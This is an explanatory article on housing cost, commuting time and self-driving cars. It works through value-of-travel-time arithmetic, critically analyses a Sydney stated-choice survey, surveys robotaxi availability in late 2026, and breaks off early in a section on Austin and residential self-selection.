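# Where people live and whether they would commute by self-driving car

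## Housing cost, commuting time and self-driving cars

A self-driving car drives itself for the whole trip, so nobody in it has to watch the road. A household may own one, or a fleet operator may run it as a robotaxi and charge by the ride. For more than a decade, transport researchers have studied how such cars would affect commuting and, through it, where people choose to live. The reasoning is that if an hour in the car becomes less of a burden, a cheap home an hour from the office becomes more attractive, and if enough households choose such homes, the city spreads. Each step is open to doubt, and the surveys, experiments and city models used to test this reasoning do not all agree.

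New forms of transport have spread cities out before. Glaeser's *Infrastructure and Urban Form* (2020) traces this from horse-drawn omnibuses and subways to the car, which together with the highway greatly extended how far people could commute in forty minutes. He describes three steps: somebody invents a vehicle, a country builds a network for it, and people rebuild their cities around both. The process is slow. Karl Benz built his motor car in 1885, Henry Ford's first Model T came 23 years later, and the United States then spent at least 60 years building roads to suit it. Self-driving cars can start on existing roads, so building the network may be quicker this time, but houses still take as long to build as they did. Brookings' *How autonomous vehicles could change cities* (2025) draws the same comparison with railways and subways, and suggests that commuting zones could widen once people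 can work or watch a film on the way.

### Why the home and the commute are one decision

Homes near a large concentration of jobs usually cost more than similar homes farther out. In *Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences*, Krueger, Rashidi and Dixit (2019) describe the search for a home as a trade-off between housing expenses and the time and money it takes to reach work and other regular destinations.

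To compare rent with commuting time, economists convert hours into money using the value of travel time, which is the amount a person would pay to shorten travel by one hour. This value depends on the journey as well as the person. Most people, for example, would pay more to avoid an hour of stop-and-go driving than an hour in a comfortable train seat. The generalised cost of a trip is its money cost plus the hours it takes multiplied by the value of travel time. *Automation and the Value of Time in Passenger Transport* (2019), a discussion paper from the International Transport Forum, starts from the premise that freeing the driver from driving should lower the value of travel time and therefore the generalised cost.

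A commuter who rents near work might find a similar home farther out for $500 a month less. The drive would take half an hour longer each way, or 20 hours more over a month of 20 working days, and running costs would rise by $140 a month. The commuter would save $360 a month in exchange for those 20 hours, so moving would be worthwhile only for someone who values an hour of their time at less than $18.

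A driver who values travel time at $20 an hour stays, because the longer commute adds $540 in generalised cost ($140 in running costs plus $400 in time) and moving saves only $500 in rent. If riding in a self-driving car cuts the value of travel time by 30%, to $14 an hour, the same 20 hours are valued at $280 and the total falls to $420. The same person then moves out and is $80 a month better off than if they had stayed.

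Most people are not that close to the threshold. Someone who values an hour of driving at $30 drops to $21 and still stays, while someone at $15 already had good reason to live in the outer home. A 30% cut changes the decision only for people who now value an hour at between $18 and roughly $25.70. The number of movers therefore depends on how many households fall in that band, as well as on the size of the cut. The example also assumes that rents stay fixed. If thousands of households made the same calculation, outer rents would rise and reduce the $500 saving, which is why some researchers model whole cities with a bid-rent curve (the most that households would pay at each distance from the centre).

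### What a self-driving car could change in the sum

Less stress and more usable time both lower the value of travel time. A person who no longer has to brake, merge and watch for cyclists may mind an hour's commute less, and may also get something done during it.

How much a money cost affects the choice of home depends on whether it grows with distance. Singleton (2019), in *Discussing the "positive utilities" of autonomous vehicles*, cites experiments in which people would pay roughly $5,000 to $7,000 on average for full automation in a car. A household would pay this premium wherever it lived, so the premium does little to favour one home over the other. Robotaxi fares, however, normally rise with the length of the ride. In the example, a commuter at $14 an hour gains from the outer home only if the extra distance costs less than $220 a month.

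A self-driving car can drop its passenger at the door and go elsewhere, which saves the search for a space and perhaps the parking fee. This helps the car compete with the train, but it does not by itself favour the outer home, since a driver from the inner home has to park at the same office. It could even favour the inner home. Singleton notes the expectation that cities needing less parking could build more densely on the land this frees.

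For people who cannot drive, an outer home without a usable bus or train may have been impractical at any rent. A car that needs no licensed driver would make such a home an option, provided one was available. Singleton warns that robotaxi fleets may not serve low-density areas at all, which is where non-drivers would need them most.

### Would travellers use the time?

The boldest forecasts assume that people will use their travel time productively. Singleton quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that full adoption could be worth over $500 billion a year to the US economy because people could work in the car. The estimate assumes they would spend 30% of all travel time working, at 90% of normal productivity. Researchers who simulated travel in particular cities also assumed large cuts in the value of travel time. Several set it at half of a driver's value for time in a self-driving car, a team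 modelling Singapore used 30% of a driver's value, and two studies tested zero.

Singleton thinks these cuts are probably too big, and he most doubts that people will use the travel time productively. His first reason is that a self-driving car will likely ride like an ordinary car, and two-thirds or more of the population get motion sickness as car passengers. Passengers also feel discomfort at gentler acceleration than drivers do, partly because they cannot see the next movement coming. Engineers could make the cars accelerate as gently as trains, but when one team simulated this, the cars lost some of their advantage in getting more traffic through intersections. It may therefore be hard to make the ride smooth enough for reading while also increasing road capacity.

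Singleton's second reason is that much of what passengers already do is, he argues, a way of coping with the journey. In surveys of British rail passengers, 19% spent most of the trip looking out of the window or watching people. Another team asked 1,000 Germans about self-driving cars, and only about 13% expected to work during the trip; more were attracted by the scenery and conversation. In a model of Northern California commuters, the share travelling by car rose by only about two percentage points when self-driving cars allowed as much multitasking as commuter rail.

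Self-driving cars make travel time less of a burden, but the benefit is smaller when the car is shared. People are less comfortable using a laptop next to a stranger. In a German experiment, a privately owned self-driving car lowered the value of travel time by 31%, compared with 10% for a shared one.

He still expects the value of travel time to fall somewhat, mainly because commuters would have less stress, more comfort and time to unwind between work and home. Among commuters in Portland, Oregon, choice of transport was linked more strongly and consistently to how people felt on a journey than to what they could do on it. But he cautions that some drivers enjoy being in control and would lose that.

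For the rent-and-commute sum, the source of the relief makes no difference. A commuter who would pay $14 to avoid an hour because she spends it asleep is as likely to move as one who spends it answering email. The size of the relief makes all the difference, and here the specialists' guesses are far below the simulations. In a poll of 45 transport modellers that Singleton reports, the average guess was a cut of 10%, with answers running from a 50% cut to a 50% rise. Applied to the driver who starts at $20 an hour, the competing assumptions give these results:

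| Cut in the value of travel time | Value of an hour | Extra generalised cost per month | Result after saving $500 in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $540 | $40 worse off |
| 10% (modellers' average guess) | $18 | $500 | No difference |
| 30% (the worked example) | $14 | $420 | $80 better off |
| 50% (common in simulations) | $10 | $340 | $160 better off |
| 100% (the extreme test) | $0 | $140 | $360 better off |

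A modeller who assumes a 50% cut has therefore gone a long way towards assuming that people will move.

Singleton's argument is a position paper, and most of his evidence comes from people in trains and ordinary cars. It also has a soft spot that matters a good deal for housing. He expects time to be most usable on long trips, especially on freeways and similar roads, because a short ride is over before anyone has settled into a task. But a long freeway ride is exactly what a person takes on by moving farther out. His doubts about productive time apply with most force to ten-minute trips across town, which have little bearing on where anyone lives. (Carsickness, on the other hand, doesn't improve with distance.)

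Other evidence, however, gives good reason to believe people when they say what they would do in a self-driving car. University of Leeds' *All work and no play?* describes a survey in which Zia Wadud and Fuad Yasin Huda asked drivers in several countries this question and compared their answers with what chauffeured passengers do. The two matched closely, and the people who expected their time to become more worthwhile were also keener to use such a car. The comparison doesn't show how many dollars the intended activities are worth.

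### How researchers measure a choice that nobody can make yet

Researchers usually estimate the value of travel time by observing how people choose between saving time and saving money, for instance when they decide between a toll road and a slower free one. There are almost no such choices to observe for private self-driving cars, so researchers use stated choice experiments instead. In these surveys, people choose repeatedly among described options, and researchers vary the prices, times and other features.

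Krueger and colleagues surveyed 512 commuters in Sydney. A sample screen shows two detached houses. The first costs 550 Australian dollars a week and has two more rooms than the respondent's present home; the second costs 523 dollars a week and has no extra rooms. The commute from the first house takes 68 minutes each way and costs 10.10 dollars by ordinary car, or 47 minutes and 4.70 dollars by self-driving car. The commute from the second house takes 47 minutes by ordinary car. Each respondent chooses a house and a way of getting to work on eight such screens, each with different figures.

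In a real city, rent, distance and house size tend to vary together, so when a family chooses a large, cheap, distant house, a researcher cannot easily tell how much they disliked the distance. Because the figures on the screens are shuffled, large houses sometimes come with short commutes and small ones with long commutes, which lets the researcher separate the effects.

To turn the answers into numbers, the researcher uses a logit model, which converts the appeal of each option into the probability of choosing it. The appeal, V, is a weighted sum of the option's features: so much off for each dollar, so much off for each hour. For a choice between two homes the probability is

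P(outer) = exp(V(outer)) / [exp(V(outer)) + exp(V(inner))]

where exp(V) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. With more options, the bottom line gains one term for each. The researcher looks for the weights that would make the recorded answers most probable.

Suppose the estimated weights are 0.01 for a dollar and 0.20 for an hour, figures invented for this example. The value of travel time is then $20 an hour, which the researcher has found without asking anyone to state it. The outer home gains 3.6 in appeal from the $360 and loses 4.0 from the 20 hours, so it is 0.4 behind, and the formula gives it a probability of about 40%. If self-driving lowers the weight on an hour to 0.14, the outer home is 0.8 ahead and its probability rises to about 69%.

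In the logit model, 29 more people in every hundred choose the outer home, whereas the simple sum had one person switch from staying to moving. The logit model is more realistic because people also choose homes for reasons the researcher never measured, such as a garden or a sister living nearby. Krueger and colleagues used a mixed logit, which also lets the weights differ from person to person.

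This mathematics cannot correct for hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do in a survey and what they do when the choice is real. A respondent who chooses the outer house doesn't have to pay its rent, sit in traffic or move the children to another school. The Sydney commuters, surveyed in July 2017, also had to judge a self-driving car from pictures and written instructions, and the instructions stressed that they could work or relax in it. Krueger and colleagues caution that the hypothetical setting may have affected their results.

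The direction of the bias is unclear. People may overvalue self-driving cars when they don't have to pay for them, or undervalue a kind of rest they have never had. The match that Wadud and Huda found is reassuring about activities, but choosing a home is a much bigger commitment than choosing whether to nap or watch a film.

### What a commuter can use in late 2026

The commuter in the example needs a car that will drive from the outer home to the office every working day without anyone watching the road. As of early December 2026, a private buyer in the United States cannot in practice get one.

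In the United States, Tesla still calls its system Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In Europe, the company now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving, after Germany objected that the old name was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The driver still has to supervise, and Singleton predicted that cars of this sort would lower the value of travel time little or not at all.

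Tesla now expects to let customers' cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that even then, owners would be adding their cars to Tesla's managed fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only where that fleet already operates. Those zones are mostly small parts of cities, and the service largely avoids highways. An owner who lives outside the zones would still have no car that could drive itself from home to work.

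The company has also begun to take orders for the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) says the car is offered by invitation only at $29,990, and reports that Elon Musk said on December 3 that Tesla would sell "a few" during the month. The software that would let an owner recover a stuck car is unfinished. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, says the first buyers will not be able to use the car at all. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня*, reported in August that another company, Tensor, had promised to deliver a privately owned self-driving car during 2026, but there is no public sign yet that one has reached an owner. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, mentions an actuarial study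 that projects highly automated cars will make up only a small share of the privately owned fleet over the next decade.

Robotaxis, by contrast, are in daily use. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a November report for Fortune (Sataua, 2026). Tesla's driverless Cybercabs have carried passengers in Austin since September and in Dallas since November, according to *Tesla expands driverless Cybercab service to Dallas, its second city* (The Daily Car News, 2026). On December 2, Motional and Uber opened a driverless service in Las Vegas at ordinary Uber fares. Walford says it covers the Strip, parts of downtown and the commercial districts nearby. Someone who lives and works inside one of these service areas can already commute by self-driving car.

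Passengers cannot currently take a driverless Waymo on the freeway. The company had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of its 13 operating areas according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Sataua notes that this was the second such pause of 2026. After the first, in May, Waymo gradually resumed the rides from late July.

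Nobody has given an end date for this suspension. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the California ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the fault. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo has also recalled 4,488 cars after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, and that it had no final repair for them in late November.

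Walford notes that highway access matters commercially for airport runs and for long trips in sprawling areas such as Los Angeles and Dallas. It matters even more for the choice of a home, because commuting from the outer suburbs in a reasonable time usually requires a freeway. Suppose the half hour each way in the example assumed a freeway, and a robotaxi confined to city streets needs another half hour each way. The outer home now adds 40 hours a month instead of 20. Even if the ride cost no more than the $140 in running costs, moving would be worthwhile only for someone who values an hour at less than $9. The driver who started at $20 an hour would need that figure to fall by more than 55%. The 30% cut that was enough on the freeway would leave that driver $200 a month worse off for moving.

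## Sydney: choosing a home and a commuting mode together

Hardly anyone can yet commute from a cheap outer suburb in a self-driving car, so Krueger and colleagues asked people to choose a home and a way of commuting together from options shown on a screen. Other researchers had asked people to weigh housing against commuting, or to choose between an ordinary car and a self-driving one. According to Krueger and colleagues, nobody had studied how people's choices of home and commuting mode depend on each other when a self-driving car is an option.

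They concluded that self-driving cars would change little. On average, their respondents would pay 25.3 Australian dollars (A$) to avoid an hour's commute in an ordinary car, and A$24.0 to avoid an hour in a self-driving one. This is good evidence against many modellers' assumption that self-driving cars would halve that amount. The evidence about housing is much weaker, mainly because the rents shown on the screens hardly differed.

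### Two homes and three ways to work

The 512 respondents came from an online consumer panel. All worked or studied, commuted at least three times a week, and either rented or were paying off a mortgage. The researchers set quotas to get a mix of commutes, so a quarter of respondents travelled less than 20 minutes each way and another quarter travelled 50 minutes or more. About 55% drove to work and 35% took public transport. More than half had a university degree. The researchers do not claim that the panel represents Sydney's adults.

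On each of eight screens, a respondent chose one of two homes and one of three ways to get to work, which makes six combinations. (The 9% without a driving licence did not see the ordinary car, so they had four.) The features took these levels:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Weekly rent or mortgage payment | 5% below, equal to or 5% above the present payment |
| Size | Same number of rooms as now, one more or two more |
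| Dwelling | Apartment, townhouse or separate house |
| Neighbourhood | Mostly single-family houses; low-rise and multi-storey buildings with some businesses; high-rise buildings with some businesses |
| Age of the development | 0–5 years, 5–15 years or more than 15 years |
| Local services | None; basic shops and restaurants; basic and specialty shops and restaurants |
| Walk to local services | 10, 20 or 30 minutes |
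| Travel time each way | 5%, 25% or 50% longer than the present commute |
| Travel cost each way | A$0.10, A$0.125 or A$0.15 per minute of travel |
| Share of car time in congestion | 10%, 35% or 65% |

Travel time, cost and congestion varied separately for each commuting mode and each home. The researchers counted current commutes under 30 minutes as 30 minutes and those over 80 minutes as 80.

All the rents and travel times on the sample screen fit a respondent who now pays A$550 a week and commutes for 45 minutes. The A$550 house has two extra rooms and is in a development less than five years old, among single-family houses and a 30-minute walk from the shops. The A$523 house is in a development more than 15 years old, in a mixed neighbourhood and a 20-minute walk from the shops.

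From the newer house, the self-driving car is 21 minutes quicker than the ordinary car and costs less than half as much. From the older house, the ordinary car is 21 minutes quicker and A$2.50 cheaper. Public transport takes the same time and costs the same from either. The choices of home and commuting mode can therefore affect each other in this experiment. Someone set on driving has a reason to choose the older house, while someone drawn to the self-driving car has a reason to choose the newer one.

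The screen is a lot to take in. It has 30 entries, 14 about the houses and 16 about the commutes, and seven more screens like it follow.

### Who chose the self-driving car

Respondents chose the self-driving car in 27.2% of the 4,096 choices, the ordinary car in 35.4% and public transport in 37.3%. The 56.6% of respondents who chose the self-driving car at least once did so in nearly half of their choices, and the other 43.4% never chose it.

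In 41% of the cases where respondents chose the self-driving car, the same home had a faster way to work. If they had ignored travel time, and the levels were balanced and independent, that figure would have been about 48%. So time mattered, but many people preferred the car enough to accept a few extra minutes.

The researchers' preferred model, a mixed logit, estimates the strength of these preferences. It includes a constant for each way of travelling, which represents whatever people like or dislike about it apart from time, cost and congestion. Dividing the constant by the weight on a dollar converts it to money. For a man aged 30 to 49 with no degree and no children at home, who doesn't use ride-hailing, a self-driving car would have to be about A$16.50 a trip cheaper than an ordinary car to be equally attractive, if travel time and congestion were the same. He would pay about the same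 amount to avoid 40 minutes of travel.

Having a degree offsets about A$9.90 of that gap and using ride-hailing offsets about A$11.30, so a man who has a degree and uses ride-hailing leans slightly towards the self-driving car. Being 50 or older widens the gap by about A$5.70, though the statistical evidence for this effect is weaker. Sex made no clear difference.

The same two traits also raise the appeal of public transport, by about A$11.80 for a degree and A$9.30 for ride-hailing. People with these traits seem to be less attached to the ordinary car, rather than keen on self-driving cars in particular.

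If people dislike self-driving cars by the same amount on every trip, that dislike does not grow with distance. Neither does the extra price of buying the car, so neither one favours living closer in or further out. The value people place on an hour of travel matters more for where they choose to live.

### Is an hour in a self-driving car less of a burden?

The estimates for an hour's commute were A$25.3 by ordinary car, A$24.0 by self-driving car and A$19.0 by public transport. The self-driving figure was close to the one for driving, which is consistent with Singleton's doubts about productive travel. If riding in a self-driving car felt like sitting on a train, we would expect a figure near A$19.

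In the rent-and-commute calculation, a cut of this size would lead almost nobody to choose a different home. The driver who values an hour at $20 would value it at about $19, and the outer home would still leave them $20 a month worse off. Only people who valued an hour at between $18 and about $19 before the cut would switch to the outer home.

The 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from A$15.8 to A$38.7 for the ordinary car and from A$15.1 to A$36.4 for the self-driving car. Krueger and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the difference could be due to chance. But overlap is an imprecise test here, because they calculate both values by dividing by the same weight on travel cost, so an error in that weight raises or lowers both together.

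Comparing the two time weights directly avoids the problem. A rough calculation that treats their errors as unrelated gives a 95% range from a 39% cut to a 29% rise. This range includes the cut of roughly 30% that other researchers estimated from a Dallas–Fort Worth survey, but not the modellers' 50%. If the errors are positively correlated, as they probably are, the true range is narrower.

The size of the cut also depends on which model one believes. The researchers estimated four, and print values in dollars for the two mixed logits. Dividing the time weights by the cost weight gives the values for the simpler pair:

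| Model | Ordinary car, A$ an hour | Self-driving car, A$ an hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple logit | 19.1 | 15.4 | 19% lower |
| Logit with a steady leaning for each way of travelling | 17.5 | 19.0 | 8% higher |
| Mixed logit, tastes for time unrelated | 25.6 | 28.1 | 10% higher |
| Mixed logit, tastes for time related (preferred) | 25.3 | 24.0 | 5% lower |

A simple logit treats a person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people. Someone who picks the self-driving car every time, however long it takes, then looks like eight people who don't mind long rides. Once the model allows each person a consistent preference, the 19% discount disappears, and the fit to the answers improves far more than with any later refinement. The preferred model fits best, so its 5% is the best single figure from Sydney, but two of the four models estimate a change in the opposite direction.

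Rashidi, Waller and Axhausen (2020), in *Reduced value of time for autonomous vehicle users*, give reasons why the value of time might stay the same or even rise. Rashidi also worked on the Sydney survey. The three researchers recommend that planners test infrastructure against several assumptions about the value of time, which seems right given this table.

### Averages and individuals

Commuters vary widely in how they value time in a self-driving car, so the average can hide a group who would gain a great deal. In the preferred model, the value of an hour in the car has a mean of A$24 and a standard deviation of A$32. Taken literally, this means that about 23% of commuters have a negative value of time and would pay to make the ride longer.

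The researchers deliberately allowed for this because earlier studies had found that some people like their commute. But it is hard to believe that a quarter of the population does. The researchers assumed a bell curve, which is symmetrical, so a long tail of people who hate commuting also produces a long tail of people who love it.

The researchers' estimates suggest that the spread comes mostly from differences in how much people mind commuting by car, and much less from differences in how much relief they expect from not having to drive. The model's printed terms imply a correlation of about 0.98 between a person's dislike of an hour in a conventional car and dislike of an hour in a self-driving car, so people who strongly dislike one also tend to strongly dislike the other. The researchers instead read the spread as a sign that people differ a lot in how they see the benefits of self-driving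 cars.

The same terms give the spread of the relief, meaning the value of an hour in an ordinary car minus the value of an hour in a self-driving one. The relief averages A$1.2, with a standard deviation of about A$8. About one commuter in six would gain more than A$9 an hour, and a slightly smaller share would lose more than A$6.70. If self-driving cars lead people to move farther out, most of those people should come from the sixth who gain most, and reporting only the mean would hide this group. These figures assume the same bell curves, and nobody has checked them against what people actually do.

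### Cheaper homes and the self-driving car

Survey respondents who chose the cheaper home were not more likely to choose the self-driving car with it. They chose the cheaper home in 36% of the cases where they chose the self-driving car, compared with 41% for the ordinary car and 43% for public transport.

These percentages look low because the two homes often had the same rent. With three rent levels that appear equally often and independently for each home, the rents are equal on a third of the screens, and each home is cheaper on another third. Someone choosing at random would therefore pick the cheaper home about 33% of the time. If ties were equally common whichever travel mode people chose, then excluding them, people picked the cheaper home about 54% of the time with the self-driving car, 62% with the ordinary car and 65% with public transport.

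People who chose the self-driving car seem to have cared less about rent. The five-point gap between the two kinds of car is about two and a half times its standard error if all 4,096 choices are treated as independent, but they are not fully independent because each person made eight. Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that a more expensive home makes people want a self-driving car. People who like such cars may have had higher incomes, or may have been looking at other rows of the screen.

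The model cannot settle the matter, because of how it combines the two choices. The appeal of each combination is a sum:

V(home, mode) = H(home) + M(home, mode)

H covers the rent, rooms, neighbourhood and other features of the home. M covers the time, cost and congestion of travelling to work from that home by a particular mode, plus the person's leaning towards that mode. For someone who has settled on a home, the probability of choosing the self-driving car is

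P(self-driving | home) = exp(H + M(self-driving)) / [exp(H + M(self-driving)) + exp(H + M(ordinary)) + exp(H + M(transit))]

Every term contains exp(H), so it cancels:

P(self-driving | home) = exp(M(self-driving)) / [exp(M(self-driving)) + exp(M(ordinary)) + exp(M(transit))]

For a given home, rent doesn't affect how a person travels. It can only affect which home the person chooses, and therefore which commutes are available.

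The sample screen shows how this works. Take a renter on the sample's average renting income of A$1,559 a week: a man aged 30 to 49 with a degree and no children, who uses ride-hailing. In the simple logit his leanings towards the three modes almost cancel, which keeps the sums short. An hour takes 1.80 off the appeal by ordinary car, 1.45 by self-driving car and 1.22 by public transport. Each dollar of travel cost takes off 0.095, and each dollar of weekly rent takes off 0.0058. Leaving congestion aside, the commutes compare as follows:

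| Home and mode | Time and cost each way | Appeal of the commute, M | Probability within that home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer house, ordinary car | 68 min, A$10.10 | −3.00 | 10% |
| Newer house, self-driving car | 47 min, A$4.70 | −1.60 | 41% |
| Newer house, public transport | 47 min, A$4.70 | −1.44 | 48% |
| Older house, ordinary car | 47 min, A$5.90 | −1.97 | 30% |
| Older house, self-driving car | 68 min, A$8.40 | −2.45 | 19% |
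| Older house, public transport | 47 min, A$4.70 | −1.44 | 51% |

The newer house gains 0.81 from its rooms, age and neighbourhood, and loses 0.16 because it costs A$27 more. With the commutes included, the man has a 67% probability of choosing it. His overall probability of commuting by self-driving car is 67% of 41% plus 33% of 19%, or about 34%.

If the rent of the newer house falls by A$50, he chooses that house with a probability of 73%, and the probability that he commutes by self-driving car rises to 35%. If the rent of the older house falls by A$50 instead, the probability that he commutes by self-driving car drops to 32%. A lower rent can therefore raise or lower this probability, depending on which home has the quick self-driving ride. If both homes had the same commutes, neither discount would affect how he travels.

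This indirect effect could be important in a real city, because cheap homes tend to come with long drives and poor train service. The researchers varied rents and commutes independently, which helps in estimating the weights but means that the cheaper home was no more likely than the more expensive one to have a commute that suited a self-driving car. Estimating the indirect effect would require applying the weights to a map of actual homes and journeys.

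Features of a home might also directly affect which mode people choose. People in a house with a driveway may be keener to own a self-driving car than people in an apartment tower, even for the same journey. The model rules out this effect because it has no term that combines a feature of the home with a mode. Researchers could test for it by adding such terms and re-estimating the weights from the survey answers.

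### An hour of commuting, paid for in rent

The screens showed both rents and travel costs, so time can be priced against either. Dividing the weight on an hour by the weight on travel cost gives the A$24.0 for the self-driving car. Dividing it by the weight on housing cost gives the amount people would add to their weekly housing bill to take an hour off each one-way trip, which is A$1,061 for owners and A$520 for renters at each group's average income.

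Five days of commuting means ten one-way trips, so the housing figures come to about A$106 per commuting hour for owners and A$52 for renters. The same people, on the same screens, priced an hour in a self-driving car two to four times as high when they paid through the mortgage or rent as when they paid through the fare.

The higher figures are hard to take at face value. An average owner would want A$531 a week off the mortgage payment to accept an extra half hour each way, which is almost all of the A$537 average payment on the homes that owners chose. A renter would want A$260 off, when the average rent was A$439.

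The most likely cause is the narrow range of rents. For the respondent in the sample task, the rents of two homes could differ by at most about A$55 a week. Travel times by a given mode could differ by 21 minutes each way, or three and a half hours a week, which is worth A$84 at A$24 an hour. Rent could rarely determine the choice, and some people may have stopped reading that row. If they did, the estimated weight on rent would be too small, and the value of time, which is calculated by dividing by that weight, would be too large.

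But the narrow range of rents may not be the full explanation, because other features of the home also mattered little compared with the commute. In the preferred model, a separate house makes up for about 12 minutes of driving each way, local services for nine and an extra room for three. Half an hour of driving outweighs a separate house, local services and a newer development combined.

More than half the entries on the screen described commutes, and respondents had to choose a commuting mode as well as a home. This may have drawn their attention to travel times and fares and away from everything about the house, which would explain why the fare-based value looks ordinary while the rent-based one doesn't. Owners may also have given a bigger mortgage payment even less weight because they saw it as partly an investment.

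Krueger and colleagues raise another possibility, that people really do value time differently in long-term decisions than in short-term ones. *Assessing residential location and commuting preferences* (Kolarova, Dubernet and colleagues, 2025) reports a German survey of 1,169 employed people that gives some idea of how much of the gap this could explain. In one experiment, respondents chose between two homes that differed in cost, size, location and commuting time. In a separate experiment, they chose how to get to work. Housing costs ranged from 20% below the present level to 20% above it, four times the Sydney range.

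The published weights from the housing experiment imply that workers would pay about €16 a month for each minute cut from their one-way commute. At about 43 one-way trips a month, that is about €22 an hour (€19 to €26, allowing for rounding in the cost weight). The experiment on ways of travelling gives about €28 an hour for a car, so German workers did not appear to value their time more highly when they paid through the rent. The two surveys differ in too many ways for this to be a clean test, but the comparison suggests that the Sydney housing figures reflect the design of the screens more than any particular dislike of long commutes among people choosing a home.

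Kolarova and colleagues also argue against combining the choice of a home and a way of travelling in one task, because respondents may get confused or look only at the mode they already use. Even with separate experiments, respondents' attention flagged by the end, and the researchers removed 22% of the original sample during data cleaning.

Their concern about the burden is reasonable, but none of their choices included a self-driving car. Separate tasks also cannot show whether someone would change homes because a particular way of travelling has become available. The combined task is clumsy, but it is needed to observe that switch. A better version would keep the two choices together, drop half the housing features and let the rents differ by hundreds of dollars.

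The German survey also covers the shift to working from home, which came after the Sydney survey. On some screens, respondents were asked to imagine going to the office only two days a week. This reduced the weight they put on a minute of commuting by 23% in the housing experiment, and the weight they put on a minute in the car by 27% in the other experiment. Working from home may therefore make a long drive more tolerable by about as much as a self-driving car would under the more generous estimates. Anyone who repeats the Sydney survey will need to ask how often people travel, because the 2017 sample left out everyone who commuted fewer than three times a week.

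### Longer commutes in an unfamiliar car

Respondents could not choose to stay where they lived, and those who commuted for up to 80 minutes each way were offered only journeys at least 5% longer than their own. The increase was much larger for people who lived close to work. The researchers counted short commutes as 30 minutes, so someone with a 15-minute trip was offered only journeys of about 32, 38 or 45 minutes. They also counted every trip above 80 minutes as 80, so only people with trips of more than 84 minutes could be offered a shorter commute.

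For most respondents, the experiment therefore shows which longer commute they would choose if they had to have one, but not how many would give up a short commute for a cheaper home, which is the decision that makes a city spread. People often weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so the longer journeys could also have raised the value of time for every mode. This would affect the comparison between the two cars less, because both had the same range of times.

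The price of the self-driving car was also unusual because it was in the same range as the ordinary car and public transport, A$6 to A$9 an hour. Respondents could not tell from the screens whether they would own the self-driving car or hail it. The researchers acknowledge that ownership and pricing could change people's answers.

The Sydney study also left out parking. Xue, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the joint choice behavior of commuters' travel mode and parking options*, warn that this omission can bias the predicted share of people who would use a private self-driving car. They gave commuters in Beijing a choice that included having the car drop them at work and then park itself elsewhere. Whether people would do so depended on where the car would park, how late it might return and how much energy the extra driving would use. Including parking in the Sydney study might have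 led some more people to choose the self-driving car, without showing much about where they wanted to live.

The most serious doubt concerns the respondents' inexperience with self-driving cars. Krueger and colleagues suggest that fear of an unknown technology may have dominated the answers. Some of that fear would be captured in the per-trip constant, where it has little effect on the value of time. But if people expect to worry throughout the ride, each extra minute is worse, and the fear would hide any relief from not having to drive.

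A Dutch result fits this explanation. In *On the impact of vehicle automation on the value of travel time*, Correia and colleagues (2019) asked people about cars with interiors redesigned for work or leisure. The value of travel time was higher in the self-driving version than in a chauffeured car with the same interior. Passengers did not have to drive in either, so the absence of a human driver seems to have made the ride more of a burden.

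If inexperience with self-driving cars is the problem, a ride in one should help. In *Use of travel time in a shared automated vehicle*, Öztürker, Nordhoff and colleagues (2026) took 104 people in the Netherlands on two trips through city traffic in what looked like a robotaxi. A hidden human drove, but 74% of the passengers believed the car was driving itself. They worked on one trip and spent the other on leisure, and completed a stated choice experiment before and after the rides.

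Before the rides, the value of travel time was higher for the robotaxi than for the ordinary car or public transport. After the rides, this value fell for the robotaxi among people who would use the time to work, and passengers who had managed to concentrate fully minded time in an ordinary car more than before. Both changes shifted the gap between the two kinds of car in the robotaxi's favour.

If Sydney's commuters would react the same way, the 2017 survey understated how much relief a self-driving car would bring. I would be cautious about this, because it rests on 104 people and two short outings, which gave the novelty no time to wear off. The passengers' ratings are also mixed. After the rides, they agreed more strongly that the car was safe and that they could concentrate on work in it, but their rating of how comfortable it was to work there barely rose, and the change could be chance.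 For someone considering an outer suburb, comfort would matter most, because they would have to work in the car for an hour or more on most days.

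## Austin: how the present neighbourhood affects interest in self-driving cars

The Sydney respondents chose between homes on a screen, but where they already lived may have affected their views of self-driving cars. Someone who drives 50 minutes from an outer suburb could avoid a lot of driving. Someone in a dense district has less driving to avoid, but may be used to hailing rides and may not own a car. Self-driving cars will first make existing long commutes easier if people far out are the keenest, or compete with buses, bicycles and taxis if people in dense districts are.

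Two studies from the University of Texas at Austin, one of Austin itself and one of the whole United States, compare interest in self-driving cars among people who live in different kinds of places, which is hard to do well.

### Two neighbours who moved in for different reasons

Suppose Ana and Ben live in the same apartment building near downtown and own one car each, while a typical household in the suburbs owns two. Ana has never liked driving and picked the building because she could cycle to work. She would own one car wherever she lived. Ben moved there because his employer subsidised the rent. He had two cars in the suburbs and sold one when he learned the price of a second parking space.

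Each household in the building has one car fewer than a household in the suburbs. But living there changed only Ben's behaviour, so the building's average effect is half a car per household. The other half of the difference comes from residential self-selection, which means that people choose neighbourhoods that suit the way they already like to travel. A planner who expected every household in new dense housing to give up a car would get only half that reduction.

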